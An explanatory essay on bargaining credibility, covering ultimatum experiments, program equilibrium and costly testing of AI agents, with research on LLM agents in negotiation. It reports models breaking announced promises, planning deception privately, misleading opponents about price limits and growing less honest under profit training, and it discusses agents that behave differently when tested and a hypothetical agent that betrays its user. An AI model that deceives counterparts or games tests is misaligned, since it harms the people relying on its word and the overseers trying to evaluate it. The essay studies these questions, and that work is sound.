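| 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a cost of 4, the proposer pays out 5 euros and the responder still keeps only 1, because the other 4 go on the penalty. Once the cost reaches 6, accepting 5 would leave the responder 1 euro worse off than refusing. The threat now binds against every offer below the minimum, and the responder gets 6. (A cost of 5 makes the responder indifferent to an offer of 5, so it might or might not be enough.)

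The penalty for backing down therefore has to exceed the best offer the responder is threatening to refuse. A bigger demand needs a bigger penalty, and one that falls slightly short can be worthless to the responder. The same test applies to judging someone else's stance. A supplier that would lose €50,000 in goodwill by dropping below its list price might still discount a contract that would earn it €80,000 at the lower price.

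Fewer than 40% of the responders chose a cost high enough to make their threat fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when responders did so. The others may have wanted to remain free to accept a low offer. But a proposer can see that they are free to accept one, and by this arithmetic a selfish proposer will make a low offer.

### AI agents and the promises assigned to them

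Four studies from 2026 let AI models exchange messages or announcements before acting. None gave the models a way to bind themselves, so the studies cannot repeat the Granada comparison, but they show how far another party could rely on what a model says. Newer models have since replaced Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and all the Claude, GPT and Gemini versions they tested.

In April 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68.2%), followed by GPT-5-mini (66.7%), GPT-5 (63.9%), Llama-3.3-70B (58.9%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B (both 56.6%), GPT-5-nano (55.5%) and DeepSeek-v3.2 (54.0%). Qwen3-30B was well below the others at 29.4%.

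Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. Each prompt told a model to maximise its payout, stated what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The prompts covered every possible combination of announcements in six games, so all nine models had the same opportunities to break a promise and can be compared fairly.

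It also produced some strange promises. In one game, each player chooses whether to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, the volunteers get nothing and the others get $1 each. If no one does, everyone loses $5. Suppose the prompt says that a model and both other players have announced that they will not volunteer. If the others keep their word, the model loses $5 by keeping its own and nothing by breaking it, and breaking it leaves each of the others $6 better off. Few people would blame the model for volunteering, but doing so counts as a departure from its announcement.

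The 56.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models break promises that they chose to make. It also doesn't measure how often such situations arise in practice, because the average includes combinations of announcements that sensible players would rarely make. The breakdown by motive is more useful. Models broke the promise 72.9% of the time when doing so could help them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense.

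In most of their written reasoning, the models did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models pursued payoffs without reflection. It may also be expected because the models were assigned their announcements and never made the promises themselves. Shi and colleagues also argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own, but a model that writes its own announcement can announce what it intends to do.

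### Promises of their own

Three months later, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models write the announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading the earlier agents' announcements, and then chose its action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick.

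No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the reward depends on the least effort that anyone makes, but did so 61.9% of the time in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2's rate of breaking its word ranged from 15.3% in the effort game to 96.7% in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded.

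In the restaurant game, five diners share the bill equally, and each is tempted to mislead the others about what they will order. If all order the cheap dish, each is $3 better off, and if all order the expensive one, each is $2 better off. But a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gains $6.80, because the others pay most of the extra cost. Each diner therefore wants the rest to order the cheap dish and would say whatever makes that more likely. In the effort game, extra effort is wasted unless everyone else makes it too, so the agents have more reason to tell each other the truth.

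In the games where the models most often broke their announcements, they had usually generated a private plan to do so. In the restaurant game, such a plan preceded more than 90% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. The volunteering game was an exception for GPT-5.2, where a plan preceded only 4.5% of its broken announcements. These plans are also generated text and may not reflect what drives a model's choices. Still, a party that could read them would have learned much more than one that read only the announcements.

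Some broken announcements harmed no one. Llama agents playing among themselves often announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, and they earned almost the full $3 each. Agents also sometimes became more honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned $2 each. They announced "cheap" at first, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced "expensive".

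The models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. Llama-4-Maverick tended to treat them as commitments, and it earned less as a result. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned $0.82 a round while the others averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 while they averaged $2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's announcements. The gaps lasted all ten rounds, even though the agents saw the results of each round and wrote down how much they trusted one another. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, where an agent that breaks its announcement does not profit from others having believed it.

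### Steady play is not honest play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. In the study, pairs of small models played four simple games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

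| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Most of the average effect comes from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, these models switched between the two actions almost every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages largely stopped this switching. They had a weaker effect on the other two models, and in five combinations of model, game and setting, they made play less steady.

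The switching rate measures how often an agent changes its move, not whether it does what it says. An agent that promises to cooperate in all ten rounds and cheats in all ten has a switching rate of zero, while one that alternates between cooperating and cheating, and truthfully announces each move, has a rate of 100%. Lorè and colleagues present their measure only as one of persistence.

The content of the messages did not always matter. When Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with the latest message altered, the partner's real message lowered Falcon's expected switching by 4.4 percentage points, and unrelated text lowered it by 4.8. For Qwen, the real message lowered it by 12.9 points and unrelated text by 7.4, over half as much. Some of the drop in switching seems to come from having extra words in the prompt.

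Agents that exchanged messages cooperated more and earned higher payoffs in all four games. Steadier play also makes an agent's next move easier to predict from its record, but a bargainer would learn little from that record about whether to believe the agent's next threat.

### Claims about a price limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is the AI study closest to ordinary haggling. A buyer agent and a seller agent bargained over cheap groceries, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. Each had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only a range for its opponent's limit. The agents could say anything about their limits. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each playing against itself.

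GPT-5.2 rated the conversations on two scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means claims that mislead but are technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet about damaging facts. Agents that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average. On the credulity scale, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically, the less informed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7. So agents routinely misled their opponents about their limits, and the opponents were slightly too trusting.

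Yet the misleading claims didn't help. With every model, the agent that knew less did better, the opposite of what theory predicts. For example, when the buyer did not know the seller's limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70% of the available gain and the sellers 29%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the less informed side opened with an ambitious figure and the better informed side drifted towards it. If so, the opening offer mattered more than the agents' claims about their limits.

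These scores depend on a single judge, which was also one of the models under test. The trials also made agreement easy, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so an agent that falsely claimed it could go no lower ran little risk of losing a sale.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents to earn as much as possible from bargaining. The agents got better deals and became less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they bargained aggressively, which favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than before. A principal that trains its agent for profit may therefore get an agent whose announcements are less trustworthy, unless the other side can check them.

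## Letting the other side read the policy

A responder that bargains through a program can show the proposer that program instead of announcing a minimum. If the program contains the rule "accept 6 euros or more and refuse anything less", the proposer can tell that it will refuse an offer of 1 euro. A responder that isn't committed to a minimum can still announce one, but submitting this program would commit it to refusing the offer. This works only if the program the proposer reads is the one that runs, and the proposer needs separate evidence of that.

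Programs also make a new kind of stance possible, because each program can take the other side's code as an input and base its demand on the policy it faces. For example, a program could settle for half if the other program would too.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave this idea its standard form. Each player submits a program that takes the other players' programs as input and outputs that player's move. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

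The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 0.

Suppose both players submit the program "If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." The programs match, so both players get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz extends the method to other games. If all the programs match, they play an agreed set of moves. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. Any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves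 independently can then be a program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least that lowest payoff.

The weakness is that the programs must match exactly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone else writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions will defect against each other. Renaming one variable is enough to cause this. Two firms that write their own bargaining agents would almost never produce identical programs by accident. They could adopt a shared program in advance, but they would then have to agree on the split it imposes, which is what they were bargaining about.

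### Cooperating on proof

A program can instead examine what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every string up to a fixed length for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate too.

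Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes that series unnecessary. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. It follows from the code that if a short enough proof of this statement exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

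The limit on proof length matters even in simple cases. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is raised to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

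Two copies of CUPOD with a large limit defect against each other, by the same reasoning that makes copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two programs meet with equal limits, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD can be exploited this way because it cooperates with any program it can't prove will defect. The proof relies on the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so their searches succeed or fail together and they make opposite moves. DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, because it would then have proved that CUPOD cooperates when CUPOD in fact defects.

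The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. Facing DUPOC, it finds no such proof and cooperates. But DUPOC can predict this only by proving that the other program's search will fail, and such a proof may be longer than any the search covered. Whether the proof fits within DUPOC's limit depends on an open question in logic.

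A larger limit helps with some of these cases but can't cover all of them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for verifying what arbitrary programs do. A bargainer that wants others to prove things about its program should therefore write one that makes the proofs easy.

### Running the other program

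A program can also determine its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. The obvious version, "run the other program against me and make the same move", never finishes against a copy of itself, because each copy has to run the other before it can move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a little randomness. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 0.1, a chain of copies running one another goes through nine simulated runs on average and ends when a copy cooperates outright. Every earlier copy in the chain then cooperates too. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

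The repair lets a program that always defects exploit this one, which cooperates with it a tenth of the time. The defector earns 0.3 on average in the prisoner's dilemma above, still much less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating. A smaller ε would reduce the exploitation but lengthen the chain.

With three players, each program has two others to run. At ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more on average, so the expected number of runs grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many layers of simulation there will be, and each program passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so each layer is closer to the end. With shared random numbers, programs of this type can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues prove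 that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

Simulation gives the same result for two programs that behave alike, however differently they are written. It also works on programs that nobody can interpret, though each run may use up resources.

### A program for the 12-euro game

The following program can play either role in the 12-euro game, where a refusal leaves the proposer with 2 euros:

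```
As responder, on receiving an offer:
    accept if it is 6 or more; otherwise refuse.

As proposer, on receiving the responder's program:
    for x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6:
        run the responder's program on an offer of x
        if it accepts, offer x and stop
    if it accepted none of these, offer 6 anyway.
```

Suppose it is the proposer and faces a responder with a fixed demand of 9. It tries 1 to 6, and the responder's program refuses each one. It then offers 6, the responder refuses, and the deal fails. Against a copy of itself, it finds that the copy refuses 1 to 5 and accepts 6, so it offers 6. The copy answers without running anything, so there is no endless loop. (If the responder's program ran the proposer's before answering, a time limit would help, with silence counting as a refusal.)

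| Other side | What happens | This program gets | Other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder demanding 9 | Refuses 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Responder demanding 4 | Accepts 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Unbound responder | Accepts 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Copy of itself | Agrees on 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Proposer that always offers 1 | Meets a refusal | 0 | 2 |

The program resembles an example agent in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which demands everything if it can prove the other side will give in, and otherwise insists on at least half.

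Two copies of the program form a program equilibrium, because no other responder could get more than 6 from this proposer and no other proposer could keep more than 6 against this responder. But the program gives up a euro when it refuses the demand of 9, since paying would leave it 3 euros instead of 2. Refusing makes sense only if the responder's author can read the program before choosing a demand and see that 9 will earn nothing and 6 will earn 6. Committing first is still an advantage when code is readable, because if the demand of 9 came first and can't change, the proposer's author would do better to write a program that pays it.

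It doesn't settle the split either. If you replace 6 with any other whole number from 1 to 10 throughout the program, two copies are still in equilibrium. At 10, for example, the proposer gets 2 and can't do better.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) show how general this is in *A commitment folk theorem*. In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Theirs covers *commitment devices*, which include lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements as well as programs.

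The conditional promises in such devices can contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise "We charge $500 but will undercut any competitor's price by $50." No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the other device's eventual move. Each advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might post. "We charge $500 but will match any posted price" meets this requirement because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement.

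They prove that a suitable set of devices exists for any two-player game with finitely many moves. With these devices, the equilibria include every feasible outcome, and every average of such outcomes, that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. Each player can still play the original game without committing.

The averages add to Tennenholtz's result. In one example, a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. If the players randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most they can average while doing equally well is 3.125 each. If they could toss a coin to decide who gives way, each would average 5. Their devices can do this without an outside coin. In a simple version, each player submits a 1 or a 2, and one player wins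 if the numbers match and the other wins if they differ. Either player can make the odds even by picking at random, whatever the other does. Two bargainers could use this method to decide who gets something that can't be divided.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that having so many equilibria makes it hard for the players to choose the same one. They suggest that the parties talk first, because cheap talk is enough for them to agree on a contract that then binds them. An announcement that fails as a threat can therefore still help by proposing which program to submit. DiGiovanni is less confident that the parties will coordinate. In that model, agents may commit at different times and misjudge each other's commitments, so they can lock in incompatible demands.

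### Reading only part of the policy

Tennenholtz's programs can read each other's code in full. A real bargainer may know only that the other side uses a certain model, or may have seen its answers to a few questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this as *partial transparency*. Each program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of the code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and it depends on the one actually submitted. It can range from identifying that program with certainty to being the same whatever the opponent submits.

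The effect of letting the other side read a policy depends on whether a player can change its behaviour without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program it might submit and whatever belief it might receive, it could switch to another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. Revealing part of a policy therefore gains nothing if the player could keep the revealed features, such as the name of the model, while changing its moves. Tests have the same weakness if a player can behave differently on any input outside the test set.

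Duclaux and colleagues also computed how much transparency programs need to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each program cooperated if its belief put enough probability on opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. They called the required probability *caution*, and measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

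Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and every population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

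| Caution | Signals | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Similarity of code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Similarity of behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Similarity of behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the unsettled proof searches. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The model suggests that a partial view can be enough for a program that does not require certainty, but DUPOC loses its guarantee against exploitation when it acts on a belief instead of a proof. Because the game has only one cooperative outcome, the result covers whether the two sides cooperate but not how they would divide a gain.

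### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to find the right answers, and removed comments and names from some versions so that the models couldn't rely on them.

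| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models seem to have followed the logic of the code, since scrambling every name lowered the better models' scores by only a few points. They did worse on programs that use randomness. Newer models have since replaced them all and may read code better. But even the best model tested was wrong about one program in eight on a yes-or-no question. The programs' authors also had no reason to hide what their code did, while a bargainer might have one.

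Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game. From the second stage on, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player.

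The agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple programs that return cooperation for cooperation. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other between stages. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later-stage programs as developed independently of the opponent's last one. But a program that could respond to the opponent's moves had little need to analyse the opponent's code, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would rely on code alone in a single deal like the 12-euro game, where there are no earlier moves to learn from.

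### Can anyone read a neural agent?

All of these programs are short pieces of code, but most AI agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights. Lin and colleagues observe that these weights have no structure that another agent could readily follow, and that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Comparing two networks' weights is therefore useless unless the networks are identical. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large network's output.

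Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence would solve this. Advanced systems may be as messy inside as brains, and researchers still can't fully explain the nervous system of a roundworm with 302 neurons, even with a map of its connections. People can partly read one another because they share an evolutionary history, which separately trained AI systems lack. Leskelä allows that such systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, if being believed were valuable enough. In 2026, DiGiovanni still lists interpretability tools that make commitments verifiable as something AIs might develop.

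Even a perfectly readable agent could mislead an inspector, because it or its principal may have made arrangements elsewhere before the inspection. For example, a seller's agent might really refuse every offer below the list price while the seller runs a second agent that accepts less. Leskelä argues that ruling out such arrangements would be costly.

Inspection can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country keeps them out and the war happens. A firm might hesitate to let others inspect an agent whose instructions contain the firm's minimum price and the date it will run out of cash. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses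 private information only to programs that have committed to use it in the agreed way.

A simpler remedy is to keep the binding part of the policy small. The neural agent can negotiate, while a few lines of ordinary code decide whether to accept. In the 12-euro game, that code could be the responder's rule above, and the other side would not need to understand the network. Leskelä doubts that a module can be separated cleanly, because the rest of the agent may find ways to misuse it. For instance, if the network reports the offer to the module, it could report 6 when the offer was 4. The module must therefore receive the offer directly, and no deal can be possible without its acceptance. Simple rules also handle unexpected situations badly and can't express most complicated contracts, so they suit a minimum price better than an agreement with forty clauses.

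A principal could also train an agent for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. The observer would then know what the training rewarded, but the resulting network would still be opaque.

If the parties don't want to show each other their agents, a trusted third party can inspect them and report only whether each policy meets a stated condition. This keeps the firm's cash problem private as well as its code. Leskelä imagines a much more powerful AI system in this role, which the parties build together so that none can secretly bias it. Even this system might not understand a network and might have to judge it partly by its history and behaviour. It would also have to cost less than the parties gain from the deals it makes possible.

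Any inspection also needs the other side's cooperation. Leskelä points out that people may not want to help someone verify a threat against them. A proposer who expects the responder's code to demand 9 can decline to read it, and a minimum that the proposer hasn't seen can't raise the offer. DiGiovanni describes an agent that closes its information channels to discourage the other side from committing to a high demand, although the other side may do the same. A bargainer with a moderate demand is more likely to find a willing reader, because the reader also gains from avoiding a failed deal.

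The remaining option is to run the agent without trying to understand it. In the 12-euro game, thirteen runs, one for each possible offer, would reveal a responder's entire policy if it always gives the same answer to the same offer and behaves in tests as it does in the game. But an agent that negotiates in ordinary language can face any number of messages, so the other side can try only some of them.

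## Letting the other side run the agent when each run costs something

You can run an agent without understanding its code, but a run takes time, computing power or a hired programmer, and whoever has to provide these may decide not to run it. An owner who expects no test has less reason to send an agent that would pass one. A policy is therefore less credible when the other side can test it but might not than when a test is certain.

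### Alice and the savings agent

Kovařík and colleagues work this out for a customer, Alice, who has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A firm offers her an AI agent to manage the money. If the agent cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the firm split evenly. But the firm may have told the agent to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

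| | Agent cooperates | Agent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | Alice 25, firm 25 | Alice −100, firm 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0 each | 0 each |

Without a test, Alice should trust the agent only if it betrays her at most a fifth of the time. A firm that expected her to trust it would always betray her, because it would get 150 by betraying her and only 25 otherwise. So she walks away, and both get nothing.

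Now the firm shares the agent's code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it in a sandbox and learn what it will do. She then trusts the agent if it cooperates and walks away if it betrays her. In equilibrium, they can do business only if each side is somewhat unpredictable. If Alice is sure that the agent is honest, she can save 7 by skipping the test, and if the firm is sure that she will skip it, the firm does better to send a dishonest agent.

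Let d be the probability that the firm sends an agent that betrays. If Alice tests, she avoids the loss and expects 25(1 − d) − 7. If she trusts blindly, she expects 25(1 − d) − 100d. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7%. If the firm betrayed more often, Alice would always test, so the firm would do better to cooperate. If it betrayed less often, she would never test, so the firm would do better to betray.

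Alice's choice has to leave the firm indifferent too. Suppose she trusts blindly with probability t and tests otherwise. An honest agent earns the firm 25 either way, while a dishonest one earns 150 only when she doesn't test, or 150t on average. The two are equal when t is 1/6, so Alice tests with probability 5/6.

On average, Alice gains 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 and the firm gains 25. Alice loses her savings in about 1.2% of deals, when the agent is dishonest and she trusts it without checking. She catches a dishonest agent in nearly 6% of deals.

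Being able to test doesn't guarantee this outcome. If Alice expects the firm to betray her at least 72% of the time, a test isn't worth 7 to her, because she would rarely find an agent she could use. She walks away as before, and the firm has no reason to become more honest.

### What a cheaper test changes

If a test costs c instead of 7, the same calculation gives a betrayal rate of c/100. Alice's testing rate doesn't change, because it depends only on what the firm earns from honesty and betrayal.

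| Cost of a test | Firm betrays | Alice tests | Alice's average gain | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |

Above a cost of 20, Alice never tests and the deal collapses.

When tests get cheaper, the firm becomes more honest until a test is again worth exactly what it costs, and customers test no more often than before. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the cost changes, the tester's behaviour stays the same and the tested side's behaviour changes in proportion, except at a limited number of costs where play jumps to a different equilibrium. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how far customers can trust an agent. If betrayal paid the firm 250 instead of 150, the greater temptation would lead Alice to test more often, nine times in ten.

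These results assume that the agent can't treat a test differently from a real deal. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent that can do this to the Volkswagen diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them.

### Who gains from a test

Alice and the firm both gain because only mistrust keeps them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a class of such games, in which both sides would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the tested side could openly commit to an action. They prove that in these games, a test with a low enough cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

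Bargaining over a fixed sum often falls outside this class. In the 12-euro game, a selfish proposer who faces an unbound responder keeps 11 euros. If the proposer can test the responder's agent for free, and the responder knows it, the responder can send an agent that refuses anything below 9, which leaves the proposer 3. Here the ability to test helps only the responder, so the proposer may prefer not to have it. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) ran a bargaining experiment in which a player could commit to not seeing the other's demand. Theory predicts that players will make this commitment, and participants did learn to make it, but only after a long time.

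In other games only the tester gains. If two players each pick a number and one wins when the numbers match, that player can win every time by simulating the other. More generally, the tested side can never benefit when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Sometimes the ability to simulate a partner hurts both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could start a profitable business, after which one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money. The partner who would choose the password foresees this and refuses to start the business.

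In some games, both sides do best when a test is neither free nor too expensive. This can happen when either side can refuse to take part, and the deal would be unfair to the tester if it never tested and unfair to the tested side if the tester always did.

### What a test is worth to a proposer

A proposer who can't influence which responders it meets has a simpler problem. It believes with probability q that its responder will refuse any offer below 6. It can offer 6, offer 1, or pay to test the responder and then base its offer on the result.

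The test keeps the proposer from offering €1 to a bound responder, which would leave it with €2 instead of €6, and from offering €6 to an unbound one, when it could have kept €11. The test is therefore worth the smaller of 4q and 5(1 − q), which is €1.20 at q = 0.3 and €0.50 at q = 0.9. Its value peaks at the break-even belief of 5/9, where the proposer would otherwise be indifferent between the two offers.

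The most that a test can be worth also depends on the demand:

| Demand | Most a test can be worth |
|---|---|
| 4 | €2.00 |
| 6 | €2.22 |
| 8 | €1.56 |
| 9 | €0.89 |
| 10 | €0.00 |

No proposer would pay to test a responder that demands 10, because if the responder is bound to that demand, the proposer gets 2 euros whether it concedes or is refused. A bargainer who wants the other side to pay for a test should therefore demand less than the most it could get.

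### When a small fee destroys a commitment

A proposer who is certain about the responder gains nothing from a test. This simple fact has a surprising consequence, which we can see in an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (2014). Two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a normal or a large output, and then the follower chooses a normal or a small one. Their profits, with the leader's first, are:

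| | Follower: normal | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: normal | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower sees the leader's output for free, the leader chooses a large one. The follower then does best with a small one, and the leader earns 7. If the follower can't see it, the leader always does better with a normal output, so both choose a normal output and earn 6, which is 1 less than the leader earns when seen.

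Now suppose the follower has to pay a small fee to see the leader's output. If it is sure that the leader has chosen a large output, it saves the fee and produces little. But if the follower isn't looking, the leader can choose a normal output and earn 10 instead of 7. The follower can work this out, so it can't be sure that the leader has chosen a large output. The only equilibrium in which both firms follow fixed plans is the one where each earns 6.

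Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, proved that in a broad class of games, any fee for observing the first mover's action, however small, eliminates the value of commitment in equilibria without randomisation.

Várdy also found that commitment keeps its full value if the players randomise and the fee is low enough. In the example, if looking costs 0.1, the leader can choose a normal output 5% of the time and the follower can look three-quarters of the time. The follower is then willing to pay, and the leader earns 7 on average, as much as when looking is free. Alice and the firm are in an equilibrium of this kind, where testing is worth the fee to Alice because of the firm's occasional betrayals.

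In some games players have no reason to randomise like this. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests such as lobbying, in which one group spends money first and a rival can pay to learn how much. In the model, the first group always has a single best amount to spend, so it doesn't randomise. The rival can work out that amount without paying, and commitment is worthless in every equilibrium. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends the result to standard models of competition over prices and quantities.

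The result changes if the rival has another reason to look. A long jumper who jumps second wants to know how far the first one jumped, and can't predict it because luck affects the distance. Morgan and Várdy show that commitment keeps its full value in such tournaments if the cost of looking is small enough. A bargainer might apply this by putting its minimum price in a file that the other side will open anyway, such as one with delivery dates.

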